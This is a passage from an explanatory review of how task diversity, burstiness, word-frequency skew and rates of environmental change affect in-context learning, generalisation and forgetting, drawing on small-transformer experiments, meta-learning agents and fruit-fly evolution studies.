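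The second threshold, about 7,000 chains, is the point at which this period would become infinite. It is an extrapolation, since no finite run can show that a network will never memorise. A separate estimate, based on the shrinking share of chains that the networks memorised, gave about 5,000. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, the threshold depended mainly on the size of the summary and on the MLP that takes it as input. Removing one hidden layer from that MLP lowered the threshold by a factor of ten, so the 7,000 figure is specific to this small network and does not apply to Markov chains in general.

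A capacity limit would also explain why the threshold in Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments didn't move with longer training. But so would a switch to memorising that came after 2 million steps, and their experiments don't show which explanation is right.

### How widely the tasks are spread

Ten thousand tasks might still be nearly identical. A pupil who has practised with thousands of exchange rates between 2.9 and 3.1 could do well by always guessing 3, but would then fail on a rate of 0.5.

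Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied the spread of the training tasks separately from their number. Ten coefficients, whose squares added up to 1, defined each task as a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. The training tasks came from a cap around one pole, and the angle φ from the pole to the cap's edge set the cap's size. At 90° the cap covers half the sphere, and at 180° all of it. Every training sequence had a newly drawn task, so the number of tasks was practically unlimited.

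Networks trained on caps smaller than about 120° solved new tasks inside the cap but did worse outside it. Networks trained on larger caps did almost equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. With noisy answers, the transition moved to about 135°. The best possible predictor for the training tasks would not have generalised outside the cap, because its predictions are based only on tasks inside it. As in the experiments on the number of tasks, the networks generalised because they did not fit the training distribution perfectly.

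Specialising also had an advantage. Given only a few examples, networks trained on caps of up to about 90° made better predictions for tasks inside the cap than ordinary least squares, a standard method that assumes nothing about the coefficients.

A cap of 120° leaves out 25% of a sphere's surface in three dimensions but only about 6% in ten, where most of the surface is close to the equator. The transition was still near 120° in both cases, so it doesn't seem to depend on the share of the task space that training covers. The threshold number of tasks, by contrast, rose with the number of coefficients.

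To see how number and spread interact, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks with between 4 and 2,048 tasks and caps of different sizes.

| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | New tasks near the opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| Few | High error | High error |
| Many, from a small cap | Low error | High error |
| Many, from a large cap | Low error | Low error |

Networks trained on few tasks from a large cap did poorly even on new tasks inside the cap, probably because the training tasks were too far apart. When the number of tasks is limited, spreading them more widely can therefore make a network worse at tasks close to those it trained on.

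The angle also depends on the problem. It was about 135° for a yes-or-no version of the task. For a non-linear version it was about 60° or 135°, depending on how the researchers sampled the coefficients.

Tasks can also vary a lot in one direction and only a little in another. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory of Lu and colleagues to this case. Part of the error on new tasks depends on how well the directions of variation in the test tasks match those in the training tasks. A simple stand-in for this mismatch is the ratio of each coefficient's test variance to its training variance, averaged over the coefficients.

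| Test variances | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| 1.5 and 0.5 (same as training) | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 |
| 2 and 0 (only the first varies) | (1.33 + 0) / 2 = 0.67 |
| 0 and 2 (only the second varies) | (0 + 4) / 2 = 2 |

Adding training tasks steadily reduced the error when the mismatch was low, but could increase it when the test tasks varied mainly in directions that were weak in training. This is probably because more tasks give the network a more accurate picture of the training distribution, including which directions it can mostly ignore. Letey and colleagues derived their measure for the simplified network, but it also predicted errors in ordinary transformers. They also found that the best training distribution isn't always the one that matches the test.

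### From regression to language models

None of these thresholds can be applied directly to a large language model, because nobody knows how to count the tasks in a collection of text. Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to divide such a collection into tasks or measure its diversity. A page that contains a recipe, a unit conversion and a joke could count as one task, three tasks or hundreds. In nearly all the experiments above, each sequence also contained exactly one task, and in most of them every training task was equally common. Text has neither property, and how often things recur also affects in-context learning, as section 6 describes.

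Network size also makes it hard to apply these results to language models. Larger networks can store more tasks, and in several of the experiments they needed more tasks before they generalised. A language model has far more capacity than a two-layer transformer, but its training text also contains far more variety, and these experiments can't show which difference matters more. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), which reviews the same line of research, also describes the evidence as limited to narrower settings than in-context learning in general.

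The mechanisms are more likely than the numbers to carry over to language models. Researchers first identified induction heads in language models, and Gibson and colleagues note that others have also found internal summaries of the current task there, although nobody had traced the circuit that produces them. The automaton experiments in section 3, in which every training sequence followed a new rule, also support a link to language.

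Even in regression, training on many different tasks prepares a network for only some kinds of change. Goddard and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers failed when the inputs came from a different distribution than in training, or when the test coefficients were at right angles to all the training ones. They suspect that more varied inputs would have helped with the first problem, and their own experiments gave this some noisy support. But in other work they cite, transformers trained on a diverse set of tasks still mostly failed when tested on a different kind of relationship between inputs and answers.

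## Bursts, rare items and shifting meanings

Words in a text recur much less evenly than the tasks in most of section 5's experiments. A news story about a volcano may name it ten times, while most other stories never mention it. This pattern is called burstiness: an item appears several times close together and then not for a long while. Word frequencies also roughly follow a Zipfian distribution, in which a few words are very common and most are rare. Some words, such as "bank", change meaning with context. All three properties can affect whether a network uses its context or its weights, even when the task stays the same.

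### Characters and labels

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tested this with Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Each training sequence contained eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image, the query, whose label the transformer had to predict. Labels were arbitrary numbers, and in the basic version each character kept the same number throughout training.

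In a bursty sequence, three of the eight context images showed the same character as the query. A second character also appeared three times, so the network couldn't succeed by repeating the most common label. The network could get the answer from the context or from what it had learned on earlier sequences. In a non-bursty sequence, the images came at random from the whole collection. With 1,600 characters, the context contained the answer only about 0.5% of the time.

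Both methods give the right answer on a bursty sequence, so Chan and colleagues needed a separate test for each. The in-context test used two characters that the network had never seen, with four images of each. The characters were labelled 0 and 1 at random in every sequence, so stored labels don't help, and guessing between the two gives 50% accuracy. In the in-weights test, the labels were the same as in training but the query's character didn't appear in the context, so the network had to remember its label. Guessing is right about once in 1,600 attempts.

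### Making memory less useful

Increasing the share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. A model can use the context to solve every bursty sequence but hardly any of the others, so a larger share makes the context more useful and leaves fewer cases that require a label stored in the weights.

Chan and colleagues then kept 90% of the sequences bursty and increased the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which had the same two effects. As with extra regression tasks in section 5, a longer list is harder to store. Each stored label is also useful only a sixteenth as often. The network with 1,600 characters learned their labels more slowly even after the same number of exposures to each one, so rarity isn't the whole explanation. Rotating and flipping the images gave 12,800 characters and strengthened both effects, but some characters look the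 same after a rotation and so had more than one label.

The experiments also separately tested the effect of giving each character several possible labels, to imitate words with several meanings. Each sequence used one of a character's labels consistently. With ten possible labels, a network that had memorised them all but ignored the context would be right only one time in ten, because only the context shows which label applies. In-context learning improved as the number of labels grew.

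In-context learning was stronger when the images of each character varied more. In the simplest condition, each character had a single image. In others, the researchers added random noise to that image or used all 20 drawings. The result surprised them because variation makes it harder to match the query to an image in the context. Apparently, it made storing the labels harder by an even greater amount.

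The network's design also mattered. Chan and colleagues trained two kinds of recurrent network, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, on the same data, matching the transformer's size and depth and trying many settings. The recurrent networks never did better than chance on the in-context test. They also did worse than the transformer on the in-weights test, so they weren't simply relying on memory instead. But the simpler networks mentioned in section 1 do learn in context on other tasks, so the ability isn't unique to transformers.

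### Common and rare characters

None of these changes produced a network that was good at both kinds of learning. A skewed distribution did. Chan and colleagues ranked 12,800 characters from most to least common and set their probabilities by

p(rank *x*) ∝ 1/*x*^α

At α = 0, all the characters are equally common and the top ten make up 0.08% of the total. At α = 1 they make up about 29%, and at α = 2 about 94%.

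With no skew, the network learned in context and stored almost nothing. With a strong skew, it stored the labels of the common characters but lost its in-context learning. Near α = 1, it did well on both tests, at least for the ten most common characters. It did not memorise the rare characters at any value of α.

The skew therefore improves in-weights learning but somewhat weakens in-context learning, and α = 1 is a compromise at which this weakening is still small. Word frequencies in many languages also have an exponent of about 1, but Chan and colleagues caution that the best value may depend on how the network is trained.

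### Induction heads, step by step

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced these effects in a much smaller network, with two attention layers followed by a classifier. Its in-context learning depended on an induction head, the matching mechanism from section 3. Suppose that the context contains the character K followed by its label, 7, and that the query is another K. The mechanism has four steps:

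1. In the first layer, the position that holds the 7 attends to the position just before it, which holds the K.
2. The first layer copies the K into a spare part of the 7's representation, which now encodes "7, preceded by K".
3. In the second layer, the query attends to the position whose predecessor matches it.
4. The second layer copies the 7 to the query's position, and the classifier turns it into an answer.

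The first two steps are useless without the last two, and the last two achieve little without the first. In Reddy's simplified model, with *N* labelled items in the context, the share of the query's attention that reaches the right label is

e^y / (e^y + 2*N*), where y = *b* × e^a / (e^a + *N*)

Here *a* is the strength of step 1 and *b* is the strength of step 3. The table gives some values for *N* = 8.

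| *a* | *b* | Attention on the right label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6% |
| 5 | 0 | 6% |
| 0 | 10 | 16% |
| 5 | 10 | 99.9% |

A small change in either number barely helps a network that starts at the top of the table. Reddy found that the network first learned something easier: to guess one of the labels in the context. With 32 possible labels and eight in the context, this raises accuracy from about 3% to 12.5%. During this slow stage the classifier learned to turn labels into answers, which made better attention more useful, and accuracy then jumped. When every context contained all the possible labels, this kind of guessing had no advantage, and only two of six runs of a minimal version learned to use the context properly.

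Reddy suggests that in-weights and in-context learning proceed independently until one has removed most of the error, leaving little for the other to learn from. More characters and more variation slow in-weights learning, while more copies in the context speed up in-context learning. With a skew of α = 1, the common characters recur often enough for the network to store their labels, but the many rare ones still cause errors that train it to use the context. With a much stronger skew, the rare characters contribute too little error to have this effect.

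Reddy's network also learned both without relying on a skew, when it could solve some training sequences from the context alone and others from stored labels alone.

### Fading

In-context learning can disappear after it emerges. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained networks like those of Chan and colleagues for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times as long as in the earlier work. Every sequence was bursty, so the context always contained the answer. In-context learning rose to a peak and then faded, while in-weights learning slowly improved. The training loss kept falling, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the change.

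More characters and more images of each character both raised the peak, but more characters made the decline gentler, while more images of each made it steeper. With the total fixed at 256,000 images, 12,800 characters with 20 images each sustained in-context learning better than 1,600 characters with 160 each. A skew of α = 1 delayed the peak and slowed the decline, but at α = 2 in-context learning never appeared. The network that was good at both kinds of learning may therefore have been one whose training stopped at the right time.

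A moderate penalty on large weights prevented the fading throughout the experiments, but these networks showed little or no in-weights learning. Singh and colleagues describe fading as the opposite of grokking because the network moves from a more general method to a less general one.

Reddy saw no fading, and suggested that the 2023 networks showed it because they were larger and had a finite set of training images. Size now looks like the less likely reason, because Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found fading in a transformer with only two attention layers, in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. Their transformer trained on a fixed set of images, whereas Reddy generated new variations of each item.

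### Cooperation and competition

The method that replaced in-context learning in the 2025 experiments relied on both memory and context. Each context now had only two labelled images. The network chose the right label over the other one 98.7% of the time when the right label was present, even beside the wrong image, but did barely better than chance when it was absent. The network had learned which label belonged to each character, but could use this only to choose between the labels in the context. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning.

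Both methods use the second layer to find a label and copy it to the query. They differ in the first layer, where each label attends to the image before it during in-context learning but mostly to itself later. To check that the second layer's role stays the same, the researchers inserted its final trained version into earlier saved versions of the network. Except at the very beginning of training, the network behaved much as it had before the swap.

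Sharing a layer helps in-context learning get started. When the researchers changed the labels in every sequence, so only in-context learning could work, the network made almost no progress for a long time. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer from an ordinary run. In-context learning was therefore easier to acquire from data that also allowed the memory-based method. But the two methods compete for the first layer. After enough training on data that only the memory-based method could solve, the network never developed in-context learning, even when bursty sequences made it possible.

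In-context learning persisted when the matching image in the context was an exact copy of the query, and the same change worked in a 12-layer transformer. Singh and colleagues reason that comparing two people's drawings puts in-context learning at a disadvantage, because the other method only requires linking each drawing to a fixed label. Differences in the training data may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that variation within a character helps. In Chan and colleagues' simplest condition, each character had one image throughout training, which also made its label easy to store. In the 2025 experiment, each character still had 20 images across the training data, and only the matching images within a sequence were identical.

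*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) explains the order of events differently. It argues that a network is always moving towards the memorising solution, and that a simplified version of that solution happens to approximate the general one. On this view, the network generalises because it hasn't yet finished fitting its training data.

### From images to real text

These results are well supported for small transformers that learn to label images. The claim that the same properties explain in-context learning in language models is an inference, because Chan and colleagues didn't train on text. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the large vocabulary and skew of language might explain why nobody had documented in-context learning fading in language models. They hadn't trained language models either, but in-context learning also faded when they replaced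 the images with word representations taken from a language model.

Even for images, burstiness isn't always enough to produce in-context learning. Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* that bursty sequences failed to produce it on three collections of photographs and textures. In-context learning appeared on all three when the sequences included exact copies of the query image. On Omniglot, one copy was enough, so the researchers conclude that burstiness isn't essential. But one copy is still a repeat within the sequence, so the result mainly shows that an easy match matters more than the number of repeats.

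Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) ran a more direct test on web text in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They selected passages according to whether any pair of neighbouring tokens occurred twice within the passage. (Section 11 covers repeated documents.) Small language models developed stronger induction heads when more of the passages contained repeats, and none when only 30% did. Because selecting passages this way may also change their style or subject, the researchers then used artificial text based on real word-pair statistics.

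They varied two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens at which a word returns after appearing earlier with some successor, and reliability is the chance that the same successor follows again. Across 60 models, the boundary for forming induction heads was roughly

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

At a frequency of 0.1, the formula gives a reliability of about 0.37, and at 0.01 about 0.89. A frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1 produces as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9, but induction heads formed only when reliability was higher than frequency. Repetition helps a network learn to copy if copying usually gives the right answer.

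A Zipfian distribution made a difference only near this boundary, not when there was much more or much less repetition. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only when the word frequencies were Zipfian and the words also fell into categories. Skew may matter less for induction heads in text than the Omniglot results suggest. However, Aoyama and colleagues trained models with at most 350 million weights and didn't test how well skew preserves stored knowledge.

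Induction heads also explain only part of what language models do in context. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", a model can't copy "Lima" because it doesn't appear in the prompt. According to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is strong in small models made only of attention layers, but mainly correlational in large ones. Aoyama and colleagues cite later work that attributes learning from a few examples to a different kind of attention head.

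In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) define in-context learning more broadly, as any improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a sequence. They argue that this follows from ordinary next-token training, especially when each sequence comes from one of several different sources. Burstiness could still play a role, since a collection of documents on different topics will contain words that are common in a few documents and absent from the rest.

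## How fast the environment changes

In most of the experiments so far, the source of the data stayed the same throughout training. Real environments can change while a learner is still collecting examples, and its older examples may then mislead it. Learning is most useful at intermediate rates of change, when an environment is unfamiliar at first but stays the same long enough to be worth learning about. If the environment never changes, one stored answer is enough, and an animal can even inherit it. If it changes unpredictably at every step, past experience carries no information about what comes next.

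### Ten choices between two actions

Suppose an animal makes ten choices between two actions, such as searching for food on the left or on the right. Exactly one action pays 1 each time and the other pays nothing, so a failure is as informative as a success. A learner guesses the first time and then always repeats the action that would last have paid. If the paying action switches between choices with probability *w*, the learner expects

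0.5 + 9(1 − *w*)

This is 9.5 at *w* = 0, 8.6 at *w* = 0.1 and 5 at *w* = 0.5, which is no better than guessing every time.

Another animal inherits its choice and never changes it. Suppose the same action is rewarded throughout each lifetime, and the inherited choice is wrong for the whole of a lifetime with probability *b*. This animal's expected total reward is 10(1 − *b*), which exceeds the learner's 9.5 only if *b* is below 0.05. The threshold is this low because the learner makes only half a mistake per lifetime on average.

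With *T* choices instead of ten, the threshold is 0.5/*T*, so a longer life favours learning. A fixed choice does better than learning at error rates up to 25% when there are two choices, but only below 0.5% when there are 100.

Fast change makes learning useless only if it is also unpredictable. At *w* = 1, the rewarded action changes every time, and the learner above has an expected reward of only 0.5. But a learner that always did the opposite of what was last rewarded would have an expected reward of 9.5, because the actions alternate.

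An animal could also start with the inherited choice and then follow its experience. In a stable lifetime with *b* = 0.05, it would expect 9.95, more than either of the others. A purely fixed choice can't beat this combination in the example, because mistakes are the only drawback of learning. Evolution would favour a fixed choice only if learning had some other drawback or experience were unreliable.

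### Change between lifetimes and within them

The probabilities *b* and *w* describe two kinds of change, which Stephens (1991) separated in *Change, regularity, and value in the evolution of animal learning*. *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) summarises him as concluding that learning has an evolutionary advantage when events change between generations but are regular within a generation. In the ten-choice example, this means a large *b* and a small *w*.

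| | Regular within a lifetime | Unpredictable within a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Same at the start of each lifetime | An inherited choice is enough | An inherited choice helps only at first |
| Different at the start of each lifetime | Learning pays | Neither helps |

Learning becomes more valuable with more change between lifetimes, but less valuable with more unpredictable change within a lifetime. Anyone claiming that "changing environments favour learning" therefore needs to specify the kind of change.

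### An experiment with fruit flies

*Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2009) tested a related idea by letting fruit flies evolve. Its model compares how often a fixed action is the best one with how often experience points to the best action. If a fixed action is right 80% of the time and experience is right 70% of the time, an animal does worse by following experience than by always taking the fixed action.

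The experiment adapted a task from Kawecki's laboratory, which he describes in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*. Female flies choose between orange and pineapple jelly for laying eggs. One jelly contains quinine, which tastes bitter but has no smell. Three hours later, the flies get fresh jelly of both kinds without quinine. Flies that remember which fruit was bitter tend to lay their eggs on the other one, and the experimenters breed the next generation from those eggs.

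The flies evolved for 30 generations, according to *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), a dissertation that includes the same work. Neither how reliable experience was nor how fixed the best action was predicted the outcome alone, because the effect of each depended on the other. In Hollis and Guillette's summary of the result, in *Associative Learning in Insects*, learning emerged only when the environment was more predictable than a fixed behaviour was reliable.

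In a second experiment, Dunlap-Lehtilä varied the reliability of smells and colours separately. After 40 generations, flies from populations with reliable smells learned better about smells than about colours, while those from populations with reliable colours learned better about colours than about smells. Selection had therefore favoured learning about the particular cues that were reliable.

In Kawecki's version, the good fruit alternated between generations, so no inherited preference could help for long. The original population showed no detectable learning in this test, but within about two dozen generations all the selected populations had evolved a clear response. They learned faster than unselected flies and still avoided the bitter fruit after three hours, whereas the unselected flies lost most of their response within an hour.

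The flies selected for better learning also had shorter lives, and their larvae competed less well for food. Conversely, populations selected for slower ageing or for tolerance of poor food became worse at learning. These trade-offs could explain why wild flies haven't evolved better learning, even though they have the genetic potential for it.

Hollis and Guillette question whether such models explain how learning evolved. They argue that the ability to form simple associations probably comes with any nervous system, since many kinds of insects have it, including some that seemed very unlikely to. The models may instead describe when evolution overrides that ability. The fly experiment is compatible with this view, because a fly that always lays eggs on its inherited favourite might be unable to learn, or it might learn but not act on it. But the claim that all insects can learn goes beyond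 the evidence, since Hollis and Guillette's own survey lists no studies of mayflies, termites or earwigs.

### Agents that learn not to learn

In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) looked for the same trade-off in neural networks. They used meta-learning, in which a network's weights change slowly over many simulated lifetimes but stay fixed during each one. Within a lifetime, the network can therefore learn only in context, from its choices and payoffs so far. The weights are like inherited traits, which may or may not include a method for learning.

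In the simplest task, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. One always gives a reward of 0. The other gives an average reward μ that stays fixed for the agent's lifetime but varies between lifetimes, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of σ_p. Individual rewards vary around μ with a standard deviation of σ_l. Lifetimes differ a lot when σ_p is large, and the agent needs many attempts to estimate μ when σ_l is large.

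The best strategy is to try the uncertain option *n* times, estimate its average payoff, and then stay with whichever option looks better. For a lifetime of *T* choices, the expected total is

−*n* + (*T* − *n*) × E[μ × P(estimate > 0)]

The first term is the average loss from trying the uncertain option, and the second is the expected benefit of using what the agent has found out. The table gives the best *n* for σ_p = 1, when the uncertain option is better in about 16% of lifetimes.

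| Lifetime *T* | Noise σ_l | Best number of tries | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3 | About 22 | 25 |

An agent with only 20 choices to make should never try the uncertain option, even though this means sometimes missing a better payoff. With 100 choices, exploring is worthwhile if the noise is low but not if it is three times as high. Not learning can therefore be best either because the fixed choice is almost always right or because the agent has too little time to find out when it is wrong.

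Lange and Sprekeler trained networks across a grid of values for σ_p and σ_l, and their behaviour closely matched the theory. Some networks explored before choosing an option, while others always picked the safe one. The boundary between the two behaviours was sharp, and as the lifetime got longer, networks learned across more of the grid.

Near the boundary, training could lead to either outcome. Of 1,000 networks trained from different starting weights, under conditions where learning was slightly better in theory, many never explored and the rest explored to varying degrees. Averaging over the networks would have misleadingly suggested a moderate amount of learning.

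The researchers then trained agents to collect rewards in a small maze. A small reward was always in the same place, a medium one could be in any of 5 places, and a large one in any of 11. After reaching a reward, the agent returned to the start and could go back for more. Agents with short lifetimes repeatedly walked to the small reward. With longer lifetimes, they searched for the medium one and eventually for the large one. If the remaining time was too short for another trip to a distant reward, they switched to the small one.

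Agents trained with a lifetime of one length did worse when it was much longer or shorter, so the networks had learned a strategy suited to that length. The environment never changed during a lifetime in these experiments. Lange and Sprekeler suspect that, in a changing environment, the length of time it stays similar would play much the same role as lifetime.

### Learning rates that rise and fall

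A learner doesn't have to choose between ignoring an observation and following it completely. Many learners move their estimate part of the way:

new estimate = old estimate + η × (observation − old estimate)

The learning rate η is between 0 and 1. At 0 the learner never changes its estimate, and at 1 the estimate depends only on the latest observation.

Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina (2023), in *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms*, evolved the learning rate of simulated agents that had to predict the value of foods made from several ingredients, some nutritious and some poisonous. At each step, the ingredients' values had a fixed probability of switching between two sets. In the most extreme version, every nutritious ingredient became poisonous and every poisonous one became nutritious. Each agent started with estimates halfway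 between the two sets and received noisy feedback on each food. The best tenth of each generation survived, and mutated copies of them replaced the rest.

Larger differences between the two environments raised the learning rate, and noisier feedback lowered it. When the environments were similar and the feedback was very noisy, the learning rate fell to about zero. As the environment switched more often, the learning rate rose quickly to a peak, then gradually fell to zero.

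We can reproduce this pattern with a single value that is either 1 or −1. At each step, the value switches with probability *p*, and the learner observes it with noise of variance 1. If the learner always predicts 0, its mean squared error is 1. If it uses the updating rule for long enough that its starting point no longer matters, its error in predicting the next value is

1 − 2η × (ρ − 1/(2 − η)) / (1 − (1 − η)ρ), where ρ = 1 − 2*p*

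The table gives the learning rate with the lowest error.

| Probability of switching *p* | Best learning rate η | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |

When switches are rare, the learner can average out the noise over many observations. As they become more frequent, it has to update faster to catch up before the next one. Eventually it holds the wrong value for so long that staying at 0 is safer. For noise of variance *v*, this happens when the switch probability *p* reaches 1/(3 + *v*), so noisier feedback makes learning stop being useful at a lower switch probability.

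The learner updates fastest at *p* = 0.1, where it removes only 29% of the error, while at *p* = 0.001 it updates slowly and removes 94%. A high evolved learning rate is therefore evidence that an animal needs to adapt quickly, but not that it gains much by doing so.

Giannakakis and colleagues also put their agents in a two-dimensional world where they had to move around to find food. There, the evolved learning rate fell as the environment changed more often. These agents could go a long time without finding food, so they probably got too little feedback to keep up with rapid change. They had a second, fixed network for movement, which could correct for some errors. One evolved agent's estimates had the wrong sign, but its movement network reversed them, so this did no harm.

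### Why there is no best rate of change

The amount of change that favours learning depends on the learner, though some researchers describe it as "moderate". In the ten-choice example, suppose the feedback is wrong 20% of the time. One learner follows only the latest feedback, while another follows the majority of the last three. The table shows how often each chooses correctly once it has enough experience.

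| Probability of switching *w* | Latest feedback only | Majority of the last three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 76% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 66% |

The longer memory is clearly better in a stable world because it averages out false feedback. At *w* = 0.2, it is slightly worse because older feedback is more often out of date. An environment can therefore change too fast for one learner but not for another.

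Learning also affects what an animal should inherit. Bennati, Aguilar and Helbing (2017), in *How intelligence can change the course of evolution*, simulated animals that search for two types of food. The season determines which type is more common. An inherited aptitude *a* between 0 and 1 determines how good an animal is at finding each type. In their mathematical model, an animal that can't learn succeeds with the first type at a rate of *a*^*q* and with the second at (1 − *a*)^*q*. When *q* is above 1, specialists do better than generalists. An animal that learns can shift its skill by up to δ in either direction, and δ is larger when learning is fast relative to the length of a season.

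Suppose *q* is 2 and both types are equally common overall. The best starting points, before subtracting any penalty for learning, are as follows.

| Range of learning δ | Best inherited aptitude | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Animals that can't learn should specialise in one type of food from birth, whereas fast learners should start between the two specialisms so that they can adapt to either season. In the simulations, the non-learners split into two groups of specialists and the learners evolved into generalists. The advantage of a general starting point disappears if the seasons are too short for the animals to adapt at the speed they learn.

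Researchers also measure the benefit of learning in different ways. In a model of animals searching for food patches, Eliassen (2009) finds that learning is most efficient when there is little noise and little or no change over time, but most valuable under partly different conditions. This makes sense because a stable world is easy to learn about, but a fixed rule may work almost as well there as learning does.

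Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) compare several models in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* and conclude that the meaning of "change" varies markedly between them. A rate of 0.1 could mean a 10% chance that the environment changes per choice, per season or per generation. To compare these rates, we need to know how many observations the learner gets in each period and how reliable those observations are.

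### How networks forget

When a neural network trained in the usual way learns a new task, it can lose the ability to do an old one, even when it could have handled both. This is called catastrophic forgetting.

A network with two weights shows how training on a new task can undo what was learned on an earlier one. Its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and both weights start at zero. In task A, the inputs are 1 and 1 and the right answer is 2. Training changes the two weights equally and ends at (1, 1). In task B, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is −1. The second input is zero, so training changes only the first weight and ends at (−1, 1). The network now gets task B right but answers 0 on task A instead of 2.

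The two tasks don't conflict, because the weights (−1, 3) solve both. The network didn't reach this solution because it received no feedback on task A while training on task B. If the network trains on A and then B again, the weights end at (−1, 2), and the error on A falls from 2 to 1. Each further round halves the error, to about 0.004 after ten rounds in total.

Returning to old tasks can therefore lead a network to a solution that works for all of them. Faster change helps here because, for a fixed amount of training, slower switching allows fewer returns, so the network may only ever fit the current task. But the network also needs enough training on each visit to make progress, and real tasks may conflict in ways that these two don't.

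The ungrokking in section 4 was also a kind of forgetting, because the network lost a general method that still gave the right answers. A change in the data can remove the pressure to keep an abstraction even when the abstraction is still correct.

Fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on a new task, can also make it forget. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared training on correct examples with reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for its own attempts. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's outputs on the new task had moved from the original model's, so the size of the change in the learner matters as well as the change in the data.

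### When networks stop learning

Networks can also lose the ability to learn new tasks, a problem called loss of plasticity, which Section 1 mentioned in networks trained by reward. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied it over much longer sequences of tasks in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They trained a network to distinguish two categories of photographs, then repeatedly replaced the pair with a new one and trained the network again. Accuracy fell from about 89% on an early pair to about 77% on the 2,000th, roughly what a linear network achieved.

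Training had left the network in a poor state for further learning. Its weights had grown, many of its units had stopped responding to any input, and the remaining units had become less varied. This differs from forgetting because the researchers tested the network on the pair it had just practised. The later pairs were also no harder than the earlier ones.

Dohare and colleagues kept the network able to learn by continually resetting a small fraction of its least useful units to random values. Several of the same researchers later reset individual weights instead, in *Reinitializing Weights vs Units for Maintaining Plasticity in Neural Networks* (2025). This worked better in small networks and in networks with layer normalisation, a common step that rescales the units' activity. In larger networks without that step, the two methods worked equally well.

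Even if such resets let a network keep learning new tasks, it may still forget old ones. Freezing its weights would prevent forgetting, but it could then store nothing new in them. The best balance between learning and remembering depends on whether old tasks will return, which can't be inferred from how fast the environment changes.

### Adapting without abstracting

An environment can change at a rate that favours learning without favouring abstraction. In the ten-choice example, the learner stores only which action was last rewarded and replaces that fact whenever the rewarded action changes, so it gains no general knowledge after its first choice.

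Similarly, Giannakakis and colleagues' agents had to readjust their estimates after every switch, even though there were only two environments. A learner that remembered both sets of values could have worked out from a few foods which set applied, but the evolved updating rule had no place to store both. When the environments switched rapidly, the agents' estimates stayed somewhere between the two sets.

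Evolution had made the selected fruit flies better at learning from unpleasant experiences, not just at handling orange and pineapple. Kawecki tested whether they had also become better at learning that a smell in the air signalled violent shaking. Although this task involved a different behaviour, different smells and a different punishment, the selected flies did substantially better than the unselected ones. Both tasks involved avoiding a smell, however, so the result doesn't show that the flies had become better at learning in general.

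In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) studied when evolution finds a general solution. They simulated networks of genes that influence each other as an organism develops. Selection favoured one target body plan for a while and then switched to another, and all the targets belonged to a family with a shared structure. They asked whether the evolved networks could also produce members of the family that selection had never favoured.

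When the target changed too slowly, selection fitted the networks to the current target, and they lost the features it shared with earlier targets. Moderately fast switching helped the networks keep features of several targets. But they could still overfit, becoming very good at producing past targets and worse at producing new members of the family. Random variation in the targets reduced overfitting, as did a penalty on connections between genes, especially one that favoured having few connections. Such a penalty is similar to the description length in section 1, because a network with fewer connections takes fewer bits to describe and has less room to store each target separately.

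In these simulations, a suitable rate of change led to generalisation only when there was also some pressure against storing the targets one by one. The targets also had to have something in common for evolution to find, which depends on whether their parts recur (section 9) and whether the variation exposes coincidences (section 8).

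## What must vary for stable causes to stand out

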